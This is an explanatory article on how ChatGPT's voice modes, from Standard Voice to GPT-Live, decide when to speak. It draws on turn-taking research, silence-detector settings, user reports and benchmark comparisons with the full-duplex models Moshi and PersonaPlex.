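# Turn-taking in ChatGPT's GPT-Live voice mode

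## How people take turns, and what a voice assistant must decide

GPT-Live is a family of speech models that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's voice feature on 8 July 2026. It listens and speaks at the same time, whereas ChatGPT's earlier voice modes waited for the user to stop before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model can therefore say "mhmm" while the user talks, stop when the user interrupts, wait while the user pauses to think, slow down or stay quiet on request, and focus on the user's voice over traffic or nearby conversation. It can also hand a harder question to another model and keep talking while that model works. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* listed GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip as the current versions.

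Most of these behaviors are about who speaks when. Linguists have terms for this, and engineers have added a few more.

| Term | Meaning | Spoken example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | A stretch of talk during which one speaker holds the conversation | "I missed the bus, so I walked," all from one person |
| Floor | The right to speak at a given moment | "Go on, you first" gives it away |
| Pause | A silence inside one speaker's turn, after which the same speaker goes on | "I'll have the ... soup, please" |
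| Acknowledgment (backchannel) | A short sound or word that shows attention without taking the floor | "Mhmm," while a friend is still telling a story |
| Interruption | Speech that starts while the other party is talking and aims to take the floor | "Sorry, which exit?" in the middle of directions |
| Response latency | The time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply | "What's the time?", 0.3 seconds of silence, "Ten past four" |
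| Turn-based | Describes a system that begins a reply only after judging the user's turn complete | "Add milk to my list," a wait while the system makes sure, then "Done" |
| Full-duplex | Describes a system that takes in audio and produces audio at the same time | "The first train leaves at ..." breaks off because the user has just said "tomorrow, I mean" |

A silence within one person's turn is called a pause, and a silence between two people's turns is called a gap. A microphone records the same silence in both cases, which causes much of the difficulty for a voice assistant. For example, a user might say "Book a table for", pause for 0.9 seconds, and then say "six people, near the station". Any human listener would know during the pause that more is coming, but a voice assistant has to infer it.

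### The rules of ordinary talk

The standard account of how people take turns comes from *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), which drew on tape recordings of natural conversation. It started from three observations: overwhelmingly, one person talks at a time; overlaps are common but brief; and most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap. Nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand, so the participants must be settling them as they talk.

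They build turns, on this account, out of units: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes a single word. A listener can tell from the first part of a unit roughly what it will take to finish it. The point where a unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", and there a small set of rules applies, in this order:

1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for instance by asking that person a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
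2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on.

When the speaker goes on, the rules apply again at the next point where the turn could end. Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* that when there are only two parties, the next speaker is by default the other one.

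In the restaurant request, "Book a table for" cannot be a finished unit because "for" still needs its object, so the 0.9 seconds of silence after it do not create a transition-relevance place. The next possible ending is harder to judge, because "Book a table for six people" is a complete request. A listener who started to answer there would be following the turn-taking rules but would talk over "near the station".

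The same rules account for most overlap. Two people may both start at the first opportunity, or a speaker may stretch the last word or add "please" after the listener has judged the turn complete. These overlaps tend to be short because they occur where the first speaker was about to stop. In 348 American telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk, Levinson and Torreira found that both people spoke at once only 3.8% of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved an acknowledgment or a brief word of agreement, not an attempt to take the turn.

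### How short the gaps are

If the rules are right, gaps should be short in every language. Stivers and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, using ten languages that ranged from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. Speakers of all ten avoided overlap and kept silences short, and each language's average gap was within about 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. A later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, gives that mean as 208 milliseconds, with averages ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. These figures come from answers to yes/no questions, and Levinson and Torreira note that the coding also counted early nods and audible in-breaths as responses, which shortens the gaps somewhat.

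The average gap between turns varies across studies. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages in which the gap averaged 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* describes conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, where the average gap between question and answer was 0.75 seconds and about half of all silences lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but 200 milliseconds is better read as a typical value than as a constant. A silence that sounds awkward in one community may be ordinary in another.

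The most detailed recent measurements come from *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing machines. It contains about 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors recorded in separate booths. The 154 dialogues cover six kinds of talk, from casual chat to argument and storytelling, and three annotators labeled each one. In this corpus, excluding interruptions that took the floor, the next speaker started a median of 151 milliseconds *before* the current turn ended. With those interruptions included, the median was 281 milliseconds before the end.

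This result differs from the positive averages above partly because the earlier study timed answers to yes/no questions, while TurnBench timed every change of speaker. The TurnBench conversations also had more overlap. In them, 64% of changes of speaker began in overlap, compared with 43% in the telephone corpus that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison. They attribute the difference to types of conversation in which people interrupt often. The 151-millisecond figure therefore describes this corpus better than human conversation in general, but the finding that people often start speaking before there is any silence applies more widely.

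When a change of speaker did leave a silence, its median length was 0.38 seconds, shorter than the 0.51-second median for pauses inside a turn. The telephone corpus shows nearly the same two values. The third rule predicts this difference, since a speaker who continues has first left time for someone else to start. A listener, human or machine, will therefore have trouble telling the two kinds of silence apart by length alone.

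### Why waiting for silence is too slow

People could not reply this quickly if they waited for silence before responding. Levinson and Torreira estimate that a silence takes about 200 milliseconds to become recognizable, because consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds. Starting to say even a single prepared vowel takes at least another 200 milliseconds, and choosing between two prepared responses takes about 350. A listener who had to make that choice would start replying about 550 milliseconds after the turn ended, but 70 to 82% of speaker changes in the corpora Levinson and Torreira review come within 500.

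That sum also leaves out the time needed to decide what to say. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) reports that in laboratory tasks people need 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object, and often a second or more to prepare a simple sentence. Someone who replies after 200 milliseconds must therefore have done most of the preparation while the other person was still talking.

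In one experiment that Meyer describes, participants answered quiz questions in which the decisive clue, "007", came either early or at the very end. They answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early, so they had used the rest of the question to prepare. Listeners also predict when the speaker will finish, using grammar, meaning, a drop in pitch and the lengthening of the last word. They start their prepared reply as the end approaches.

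Heldner and Edlund, whose challenge Levinson and Torreira discuss, doubted that turn-taking depends so heavily on prediction. They pointed out that 41 to 45% of the intervals in their corpora exceeded 200 milliseconds, which they considered long enough for a simple reaction to silence or to the melody just before it. The 550-millisecond estimate makes a reaction to silence unlikely for most replies, but Levinson and Torreira largely accept that people could be reacting to the melody. People also do not always prepare as early as they could. In another experiment in Meyer's review, speakers who had to follow a long description began planning only near its end, which spared them from holding a sentence in memory. Still, waiting for silence cannot explain replies that begin before the previous turn is over.

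### The choices open to a listener

At each moment, a listener can stay silent, acknowledge the speaker, or take the floor. Someone already speaking can continue or stop. OpenAI says GPT-Live makes decisions like these many times per second, and that it can also choose to use a tool.

In the restaurant request, the assistant should stay silent during the 0.9-second pause, although a quiet "mhmm" would do little harm. It should start its reply after "near the station". If the user murmurs "okay" while it is reading out restaurants, it should continue, but if the user says "no, make it seven", it should stop.

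*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns such moments into pass-or-fail tests for voice systems. An acknowledgment must come while the user is talking, and no stretch of the system's speech during that time may exceed three seconds or ten words. A reply must start between 50 milliseconds before the end of the user's last word and 2.5 seconds after it. The pause test puts 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle of a sentence and counts any sound the system makes during it, even an "mhmm", as taking the floor. This is stricter than the definition in TurnBench, where an acknowledgment does not claim the floor however long it lasts. Such differences affect how scores from different tests compare.

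Deciding whether to continue or stop is hard because, for the first fraction of a second, an assistant can detect only that someone is speaking, whether the words are "okay" or "no, make it seven." Jiang and colleagues found about seven acknowledgments in their corpus for every interruption that took the floor, so an assistant that stopped at every sound would be wrong most of the time. One detector they tested, a component of OpenAI's developer interface that distinguishes only sound from silence, flagged interruptions after a median of 184 milliseconds but also fired on 46% of the acknowledgments and noises. A research model called VAP (voice activity projection), which predicts who will speak next, caught 94.5% of interruptions with 10.7% false alarms, but took almost a second. That may be soon enough, because the people in the recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after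 someone interrupted them.

The words alone may not show whether a voice assistant should yield when someone talks over it. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, a survey of how researchers test these systems, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) describe a benchmark that plays the same overlapping words after two different conversations. The system should yield in one and keep talking in the other, so a system that always does the same thing fails. They argue that knowing a turn is about to end and deciding whether to speak are separate problems.

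### Too early or too late

ChatGPT's earlier voice modes worked roughly by replying after a fixed length of silence. A longer limit makes the assistant less likely to interrupt slower speakers, but it delays every reply. If a user making a booking pauses for 0.9 seconds before saying "six people", an assistant with a 0.5-second limit asks "For how many?" 0.4 seconds before the user continues, and they talk over each other. With a one-second limit, the assistant waits through the pause, but it also takes at least a second to answer a simple question like "What's the time?"

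People also read meaning into a slow reply. According to Levinson and Torreira, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more in human conversation tend to precede unwelcome answers, and listeners in experiments begin to suspect one at about 600. They quote a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers his own question with "probably not". Meyer cites a study in which quick replies were correlated with stronger feelings of connection, though the correlation doesn't show which causes which. People may well be more patient with a machine, but a second of silence after a simple question still leaves them wondering whether it heard them.

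TurnBench puts numbers on both errors. For each turn detector, the component that decides the user has finished, Jiang and colleagues counted how many real turn ends it caught (from a quarter of a second before the end to three seconds after) and how many pauses it mistook for one. These are five of the 14 systems:

| System | Basis for the decision | Turn ends caught | Pauses mistaken for turn ends | Median delay |
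|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple energy detector | Loudness | 71.8% | 63.2% | 117 ms before the end |
| OpenAI Server VAD | Length of silence | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI Semantic VAD | Silence, plus whether the words seem finished | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| VAP | Prediction of who will be speaking | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live (Google) | The model's own decision to speak | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |

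The energy detector comes close to human timing, but only because it fires at nearly every silence. One of OpenAI's two detectors is quick but interrupts at half of the pauses. The other almost never interrupts but fails to detect seven out of ten turn ends within the three-second limit. Gemini's delay includes the time spent generating the reply and sending it over the network, so it is not fully comparable with the others. GPT-Live is not included because the tests of OpenAI's and Google's systems date from June 2026, the month before its launch. No system with an acceptable rate of false alarms came near the human timing of 151 milliseconds before the end of a turn.

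A delay figure alone is not enough to judge a system, and Negi and colleagues warn that a paper reporting only its fastest setting hides how much accuracy was lost to reach that speed. But the table also shows that VAP was faster than the Semantic VAD and caught almost three times as many turn ends, with a few more false alarms. Changing a silence limit reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, but predicting more accurately what the speaker will do next can reduce both.

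A machine can also prepare a reply before committing to it, as people do. Negi and colleagues describe a system that predicts the end of the user's turn and starts composing a reply before the turn ends, then discards it if the user goes on. This cut the average delay by 505 milliseconds but required 28.4% more speculative computation. With the restaurant request, such a system could draft "For how many?" during the pause and discard it at the word "six", without the user hearing the mistake.

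## 2023 to 2025: ChatGPT voice modes that waited for silence

In ChatGPT's first two voice modes, a small turn detector estimated when the user had finished speaking, and only then could the much larger language model start on a reply, as OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026).

### Standard Voice: three models in a row

ChatGPT's first voice mode, later called Standard Voice, appeared on 25 September 2023 for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date its opening to all free users to 21 November. It was a cascaded system, meaning a chain of separate models. Going by OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) and later descriptions, a spoken request for a restaurant table went through these steps:

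1. The turn detector judged that the user had finished.
2. Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recognition system, turned the recording into text.
3. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 read the text and wrote a reply.
4. A text-to-speech model read the reply aloud in one of five voices, which OpenAI had created with professional actors.

Each model could start only after the one before it had finished. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The longer delay is about 26 times the average gap between human speakers in the ten-language study. OpenAI did not break these totals down by model, but if the transcription and speech models took the same time with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4, then GPT-4 accounted for at least 2.6 of the 5.4 seconds.

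The hand-offs also lost information. GPT-4 received only the transcript, so it had no direct access to the user's tone, the number of people speaking or the background noise. A transcript of "near the station" looks the same whether the user says it firmly or trails off in doubt. The system could not laugh, sing or express emotion in its replies. Transcription also removes the changes in pitch and length that help human listeners predict the end of a turn. The language model could judge better than any other component whether a sentence was complete, but it received the words only after the detector had ended the turn.

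Standard Voice still took about five seconds per turn at the end of its life, according to *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) by Agora, a company that sells networks for live audio. On 9 July 2026, Agora's engineers played recorded speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth and timed the replies.

Users of the mode could avoid relying on automatic detection by holding down a button in the middle of the screen while they spoke, according to posts in *Feature Request*, a long thread on OpenAI's user forum. The turn lasted until they let go. People who relied on automatic detection had the same trouble as later users. In another thread, *How to make GPT (Voice) allow user more time to talk*, one asked for a longer wait before the reply, and a second agreed that the mode made people talk unnaturally.

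### Advanced Voice: one model, with a turn detector in front

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model that instead took in and produced audio within a single neural network, so it had access to the user's tone and could laugh or sing in reply. Digital Trends reported that Advanced Voice, the ChatGPT mode built on GPT-4o, went to a few subscribers of the paid Plus plan that summer and to all of them by the fall. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, Advanced Voice felt like a major upgrade over assistants such as Siri and Alexa until its limitations became more noticeable.

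GPT-4o could process speech directly, but a turn detector still decided when it started speaking, which was the main limitation for conversation. Uberti and Malkani write that the model handled more of the interaction, but that the interaction stayed turn-based.

OpenAI said that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 on average. Those times are close to human timing, but they probably leave out the detector's wait for silence, which by default is longer than 320 milliseconds in OpenAI's developer products. In Agora's tests, Advanced Voice was slower, with a median delay of about 1.3 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply, and one reply in ten took more than 2.3 seconds. These figures include delays from the network and the phone, and they come from one device in one place. Still, they suggest that the model's response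 time was a small part of the wait.

### One request, three silence limits

OpenAI has documented a silence detector for its developer interface, through which other companies build voice products on its models. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes three settings for it:

- The **threshold**, from 0 to 1, sets how loud a sound must be to count as speech.
- The **prefix padding** is the amount of audio that the system keeps from just before it detected speech, so that the first consonant is not lost.
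- The **silence duration** is how long the quiet must last before the detector declares the turn over.

*Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's Java software library, lists the defaults as 0.5 for the speech detection threshold, 300 milliseconds for the audio included before detected speech, and 500 milliseconds for the silence that marks the end of speech. According to the same page, with a shorter silence duration the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user".

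In the restaurant request, the user pauses for 0.9 seconds after "Book a table for". The table shows what happens with three silence limits, assuming no network delays and a model response time of 320 milliseconds, GPT-4o's stated average.

| Silence limit | During the 0.9-second pause | Delay the limit adds to every finished turn | Total wait after "near the station" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | Fires 0.6 s before the user goes on; the reply becomes audible 0.28 s before "six" | 0.3 s | 0.62 s |
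| 500 ms | Fires 0.4 s before the user goes on; the reply becomes audible 0.08 s before "six" | 0.5 s | 0.82 s |
| 1,000 ms | Does not fire | 1.0 s | 1.32 s |

At 300 milliseconds, the assistant has already started asking "For how many?" when the user continues. At 500 milliseconds, the two start speaking almost together, which is no better for the user. In both cases, the detector also splits the request, so the model receives "Book a table for" as one complete turn and "six people, near the station" as the next.

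The one-second limit keeps the request whole, but it adds 20 seconds of silence over 20 turns, compared with 6 seconds at the shortest setting. It also cuts off a speaker who pauses for 1.2 seconds to think.

No silence limit suits even this one request, because any limit long enough to keep the system from replying during the user's pause also delays its reply long enough for people to read meaning into the silence.

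### Noise and interruptions

Silence detectors work poorly in noisy places, such as a kitchen or a moving car. If a bus passes just after "near the station" and its noise stays above the threshold, the silence timer never starts and the reply comes late. If a door slams while the user is thinking, the detector may count the slam as speech and the quiet after it as the end of a turn. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that background noise could trigger a reply in this way. A developer can raise the threshold to keep out noise, but the detector may then miss quiet speech, including the ends of sentences, where many people speak more softly.

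In the developer interface, the detector also cuts off the assistant's reply by default when it detects that the user has started speaking, according to LangChain's *OpenAIClient.Beta.Realtime.Sessions.Session.TurnDetection*, a reference page from a company that makes programming tools. The application can then cut the stored reply at the millisecond when playback stopped, using a command documented in Microsoft's *Realtime audio reference*. Because a model can generate speech faster than the phone plays it, the record of the conversation would otherwise include restaurants that the user never heard, and the model could misinterpret a follow-up such as "the second one."

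By default, the assistant stops talking whether it hears a murmured "okay", a correction such as "no, make it seven", or a voice from the next table.

Agora tested this in the ChatGPT app, with 30 trials per condition. Every deliberate interruption succeeded in both older modes, and Advanced Voice fell silent after about 0.9 seconds. But when Agora played other people's speech in the background while ChatGPT was talking, Standard Voice stopped all 30 times and Advanced Voice stopped 20 times. Both modes understood the main speaker perfectly in the same noise, so the unwanted stops were not due to difficulty making out words.

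Coughs stopped Advanced Voice only twice in 30 trials. Its detector therefore probably responded to speech-like sound and not just loudness, although a cough may also be too short to trigger it. Agora's engineers noticed that the older modes sometimes treated an "mhmm" as a new turn and changed the subject, but they did not count these cases.

### Detectors that also weigh the words

OpenAI offers developers a second detector, called semantic VAD, which estimates from the user's words whether the turn is over. It still detects silence, but how long it waits depends on that estimate. OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, a page of its developer reference, gives the example of a user who trails off with "uhhm". The detector assigns a low probability that the turn has ended and waits longer. A definite statement gets a high probability and a short wait. Developers can also adjust the detector's "eagerness".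 The low setting gives users more time, and the high setting ends the turn as soon as possible.

For the restaurant request, such a detector should wait after "Book a table for", because the sentence is clearly unfinished, and answer promptly after "near the station". It could still answer too early if the user paused after "six people", where the request already sounds complete.

Developers reported mixed results with semantic VAD. One wrote in *Realtime semantic VAD not working* that it behaved like the silence-based detector, even at low eagerness, and never waited through an "ummmm" or a mid-sentence pause. Another, in *Semantic VAD might not be working with transcription mode*, saw it wait about five seconds after a filler word in a conversation test, but not in transcription. The TurnBench results, with few interruptions but many missed turn ends, fit the second account better. Researchers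 have also measured how GPT-Realtime, OpenAI's family of turn-based speech models for developers, handles real pauses.

These settings belong to the developer interface. OpenAI has not published the ChatGPT app's silence limit, its loudness threshold or any rule for weighing words, and users had no pause setting to adjust. OpenAI says only that turn detection in models like Advanced Voice was based on silence. The app may have used the developer defaults, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. People on the forum complained of interruptions after one or two seconds. If these impressions are roughly right, the app's silence limit was longer than 500 milliseconds or changed with the situation.

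### The March 2025 update

By early 2025 the interruptions were well known. Neowin's *OpenAI announces new improvements for ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* notes that OpenAI had already advised iPhone owners to turn on Voice Isolation, a microphone setting that filters out most sounds except the user's voice. Apple's *Use Voice Isolation, Wide Spectrum, or Automatic Mic Mode* lists it for the iPhone XR, XS and later models, and people can switch it on from the Control Center during a call. The setting could reduce false starts caused by traffic or a television, but it could not help someone who had stopped to think, because a pause is silent with or without the filter.

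In March 2025 OpenAI released a new version of Advanced Voice that was meant to interrupt less and give people time to gather their thoughts. All users got it, and paying users also got a more direct and concise personality, according to the announcement reproduced in iClarified's *ChatGPT voice mode now interrupts you less*. Coombes's *ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode just got a free upgrade* describes a video in which OpenAI researcher Manuka Stratta paused in odd places and the model waited for the rest.

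OpenAI released no measurements with the video and did not explain the change. Either a longer silence limit or a detector that takes the speaker's words into account would produce the behavior shown. A longer or more flexible wait seems somewhat more likely, because OpenAI still described turn detection in this kind of model as silence-based in 2026.

In *Feature Request*, one poster complained that the problem was still unsolved after a year. Several people wanted the hold button back, and one suggested a setting with options such as "relaxed" and "brisk". A tester of Advanced Voice had made much the same request in *URGENT*, saying that "premature silence detection" cut off complex thoughts. For another user, ChatGPT kept breaking off its own replies in a quiet room, and the transcript sometimes contained words the user had not spoken. This also happened with wired headphones, which makes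 it less likely that the phone was picking up ChatGPT's voice from its speaker.

Spoken instructions to wait did not help much. A user who often talked to ChatGPT while driving asked it to reply only after the word "over". It agreed but still interrupted. *Be Quiet! ChatGPT Will Not Shut Up!* (Toback, 2026) describes a similar trial at Duke University, in which Toback told both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to wait for the words "please begin". ChatGPT repeated the instruction correctly but cut in at every pause, apologized, and did it again seconds later. Gemini waited much longer, at times a little too long.

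Toback's explanation that the silence detector overrode the instruction fits the design OpenAI's engineers describe. The language model could understand a request to wait, but a separate component ran the timer, and agreeing to wait did not change the timer's setting. Once the detector had fired, the model could have stayed silent only by producing an empty reply. Toback tested each assistant informally in a car, so the comparison with Gemini is weak evidence, though it agrees with Gemini's patient but slow performance in TurnBench.

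### The dispute over Standard Voice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard Voice in 30 days and move everyone to Advanced Voice. Free users would get several hours of use a day, and Plus subscribers would get almost unlimited use. OpenAI saw this as replacing a slow system with a faster one, but many users disagreed.

For some users, the multi-second delay that OpenAI had worked to remove was part of what made the conversation comfortable. One person with depression wrote in *Feature Request* that the older mode's long pauses left time to work through thoughts, and that it never rushed a topic. Others valued the hold button so much that they looked for ways to avoid the newer mode. ChatGPT switched people to Standard Voice when they used up their daily allowance of Advanced Voice, and one user, on the first page of the same thread, described being "pushed back"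 as a benefit. Another found that starting a chat in text and then switching to voice brought up the older mode.

Other objections had little to do with timing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* quotes people who found the old voice warmer and the new one hurried. They also missed Standard Voice's complete answers. Its cascaded design could lose information from the user's speech, but it read out exactly what the text model had written. Advanced Voice composed its own spoken reply, which users described as a paraphrase that skipped details.

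Some people also lost tools in the change. In *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, subscribers pointed out that actions in custom GPTs, user-made versions of ChatGPT that can connect to other services, did not work in Advanced Voice. *Concern*, a post from someone who used voice while driving, makes the same case in partly identical sentences, so the two may not be independent. Because forum threads attract people with complaints, these posts explain why some users objected but can't be used to estimate how many did. TechRadar notes that others liked the new mode's speed and realism.

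OpenAI had planned to retire Standard Voice on 9 September 2025, but that day it said the mode was "special to some folks" and would stay available while the company addressed their feedback about Advanced Voice. Nine days later, it announced better and faster responses for the version of Advanced Voice that ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Both modes were still available as legacy options when GPT-Live launched in July 2026, and OpenAI later set their retirement for December of that year.

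## 2024 to mid-2026: research models that listen while they speak

A full-duplex model can speak without waiting for a separate detector to end the user's turn. OpenAI has not published how GPT-Live does this, but researchers have described other full-duplex models in detail. The clearest example is Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, *Moshi*, 2024). Moshi can talk with a person in real time, unlike dGSLM, an earlier research model that could generate both sides of a conversation, including overlaps.

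### How Moshi works

Moshi divides sound into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 per second. A component called Mimi converts each frame into eight numbers, each with 2,048 possible values. The first number mostly captures the speech sounds, and the other seven add details such as the character of the voice. Mimi can also turn the numbers back into sound. Moshi itself is a language model that predicts these numbers, much as a text model predicts the next piece of a word.

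Three streams run side by side:

- The **user's audio** comes from the microphone and keeps arriving while Moshi talks.
- **Moshi's audio** is the sound that the user hears.
- **Moshi's text** contains the words that Moshi is speaking, lined up with the audio.

The text stream helps Moshi produce sensible speech. With it, Moshi correctly answered 22.8% of spoken trivia questions, while a version without it answered 7.3%. Because people speak only a few words per second, about 65% of the symbols in this stream are padding, which fills the frames where no new word starts. A special symbol marks the end of the padding just before the next word.

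For every frame, a large neural network processes all three streams up to that point and chooses Moshi's next text symbol. A smaller network then chooses the eight audio numbers, one after another. Each choice is a random draw from a probability distribution:

P(next symbol | all streams in earlier frames, symbols already chosen for this frame)

Moshi generates audio in every frame, even when it isn't speaking. In those frames, the text stream contains padding and the audio numbers decode to near-silence. Moshi can therefore stay silent in any frame, and nothing in the streams marks where one turn ends and the next begins.

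Moshi takes 80 milliseconds to collect a frame. The seven detail numbers also lag one frame behind the first, because Défossez and colleagues found that this improved the speech. These delays add up to 160 milliseconds in theory, and the measured figure was about 200, close to the average human gap in the ten-language study. This is the shortest time in which Moshi can react to a sound, but the model may wait much longer before replying, or start before the user has finished.

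### Waiting, acknowledging and yielding

The table shows how the restaurant request would pass through the streams if Moshi made a good choice in every frame. The fourth row adds a moment from a longer story.

| Moment | User's audio | Moshi's text | Moshi's audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "Book a table for" | Speech | Padding | Near-silence |
| The user pauses for 0.9 seconds, about 11 frames | Near-silence | Padding | Near-silence |
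| The user finishes with "six people, near the station" | Speech, then near-silence | Padding, then the first word of the reply | Near-silence, then speech |
| The user is in the middle of a long story | Speech | "Mhmm", then padding | A short sound, then near-silence |
| The user murmurs "okay" while Moshi lists restaurants | A short sound | The next words of the list | Speech |
| The user says "no, make it seven" during the list | Speech | Padding | Speech, then near-silence |

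Moshi waits without using a timer. In each of the 11 frames, it chooses again between silence and a first word, with the user's unfinished "for" still in its context. If people in the training recordings rarely started speaking after such a word, silence should be much more likely.

The model has to be very likely to stay silent in each frame of a pause, because the small risks of interrupting add up. If the chance of starting to speak is 1% in each frame, the chance of an interruption over 11 frames is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. At 5% per frame, it rises to 43%. Real probabilities change from frame to frame, but the calculation shows why a model that usually makes the right choice can still interrupt many pauses.

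**An acknowledgment** is a very short stretch of speech followed by silence. An "mhmm" of 0.4 seconds takes five frames, and the user's audio keeps arriving during them. Moshi has no separate mechanism for acknowledgments, so it can also keep talking after the "mhmm" and take the user's turn by mistake.

Moshi can **yield** while speaking because the user's voice enters its input and changes the probabilities for its next frame. It can keep talking for a few frames until it's clear whether the user is saying "okay" or "no", then continue or stop accordingly. Unlike turn-based systems, it has no long stretch of unheard reply to remove from its record, because it generates its speech frame by frame.

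Researchers can also make Moshi start talking at once by inserting the symbol that ends the padding. Défossez and colleagues did this after each question in their trivia test, so the scores above do not show whether Moshi would have answered at the right moment by itself.

### Where the timing comes from

Moshi's streams make these behaviors possible, but the model has to learn from examples when each is appropriate. Its training began with a text model and seven million hours of audio, mostly English speech, in which all speakers shared one stream. The developers then used software to separate the speakers in these recordings. This gave Moshi practice with two streams, but the separated recordings contained no overlapping speech, and the stream of whoever was not talking was completely silent.

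To give Moshi realistic timing, the developers trained it on Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of telephone conversations with each caller on a separate channel. In the last stage, Moshi learned to act as an assistant from more than 20,000 hours of artificial dialogue. The instructions for writing these dialogues specified short turns and acknowledgments. The developers also added noise to some of the user's audio, along with faint, delayed copies of Moshi's voice, to prepare it for a phone whose microphone picks up sound from its speaker.

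To check Moshi's timing, they had it generate both sides of conversations and compared the results with real calls. At the randomness setting that gave the closest match, gaps totaled 4.5 seconds, compared with 4.2 in the real calls, and overlaps totaled 4.1 seconds, compared with 3.3. When they reduced the randomness, gaps rose to 12.5 seconds and overlaps fell to 1.2. Moshi's timing depends partly on a setting that users never see. Realistic totals also don't show that each silence or overlap came at a sensible moment.

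### PersonaPlex: the same design with different training

In February 2026, researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA published PersonaPlex, a modified Moshi that can take on different voices and roles. They kept Moshi's three streams and started from its trained network (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026). Before a conversation, they play a voice sample on the model's audio stream and put a description of its role, such as a bank's customer service agent, on its text stream.

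They then trained the model for six hours on eight graphics processors, using 2,250 hours of artificial conversations. Most of the conversations were customer service calls, and the rest were questions and answers. In some, the researchers made the second speaker start before the first had finished, to imitate interruptions.

This training changed the timing considerably. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of standard turn-taking tests, Moshi took the floor in 98% of the pauses from real video calls, and PersonaPlex in 66%. NVIDIA's public release of PersonaPlex, which was also trained on 1,217 hours of the Fisher calls, took the floor in 43%. It also gave acknowledgments more often and still responded at 91% of turn ends.

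The real calls probably helped, but Roy and colleagues also changed the artificial voices for the released version, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the calls. Moshi had been trained on the same collection of calls before its final training on artificial dialogue, but it still spoke during pauses. Training on natural conversation at some stage was evidently not enough to prevent this.

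### A test with real pauses and turn ends

Bastani and Modarressi (2026) compared these models with turn-based ones in *People Making Conversation*, published in October. They used 176 casual English conversations that Meta had recorded between pairs of people in the same room, choosing the liveliest from a larger set. They selected 427 pauses and 482 turn ends from these conversations and tested each system on 300 of each.

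Each system took the place of one of the two people in a recorded conversation. It received the conversation so far, then the other person's speech in real time. For each pause, the recording included the silence and the speaker resuming. The real listener had let the speaker continue each time, so the best response was to stay silent.

GPT-Live was not among the six systems. The OpenAI system tested was a GPT-Realtime model from August 2025, and Bastani and Modarressi chose its turn-detector settings themselves. They tried silence limits of 300 and 500 milliseconds, and the semantic detector at low eagerness, the setting that waits longest for the user to finish.

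| System | Stayed silent | Took the floor during the pause | Spoke only after the person had resumed | Median delay when it took the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime, 300 ms limit | 1% | 26% | 72% | 983 ms |
| GPT-Realtime, 500 ms limit | 2% | 17% | 81% | 1,065 ms |
| GPT-Realtime, semantic detector | 5% | 6% | 88% | 1,339 ms |
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% | 373 ms |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% | 216 ms |

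The semantic detector's results come from 173 of the pauses. In a few cases, mostly with PersonaPlex, a system made sounds without words, so some rows do not add up to 100%.

GPT-Realtime almost always spoke, whichever detector it used. With the two silence limits, its first words came just over a second after the pause began, while the median pause lasted 0.97 seconds. Whether it started speaking before the pause ended therefore depended mainly on the pause's length: it did so in 5% of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69% of those longer than 2.5 seconds. A low figure in the third column can simply mean that the reply came after the pause had ended. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant would then be talking over someone who had already resumed speaking.

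With the semantic detector, replies began a median of six seconds after the pause ended. Each recording finished with at least three seconds of added silence, so some of these late replies may have been responses to that silence rather than to the pause. Bastani and Modarressi also caution that GPT-Realtime's failure to stay silent reflects the detector settings they tested, because the detector triggers a reply whether or not one makes sense.

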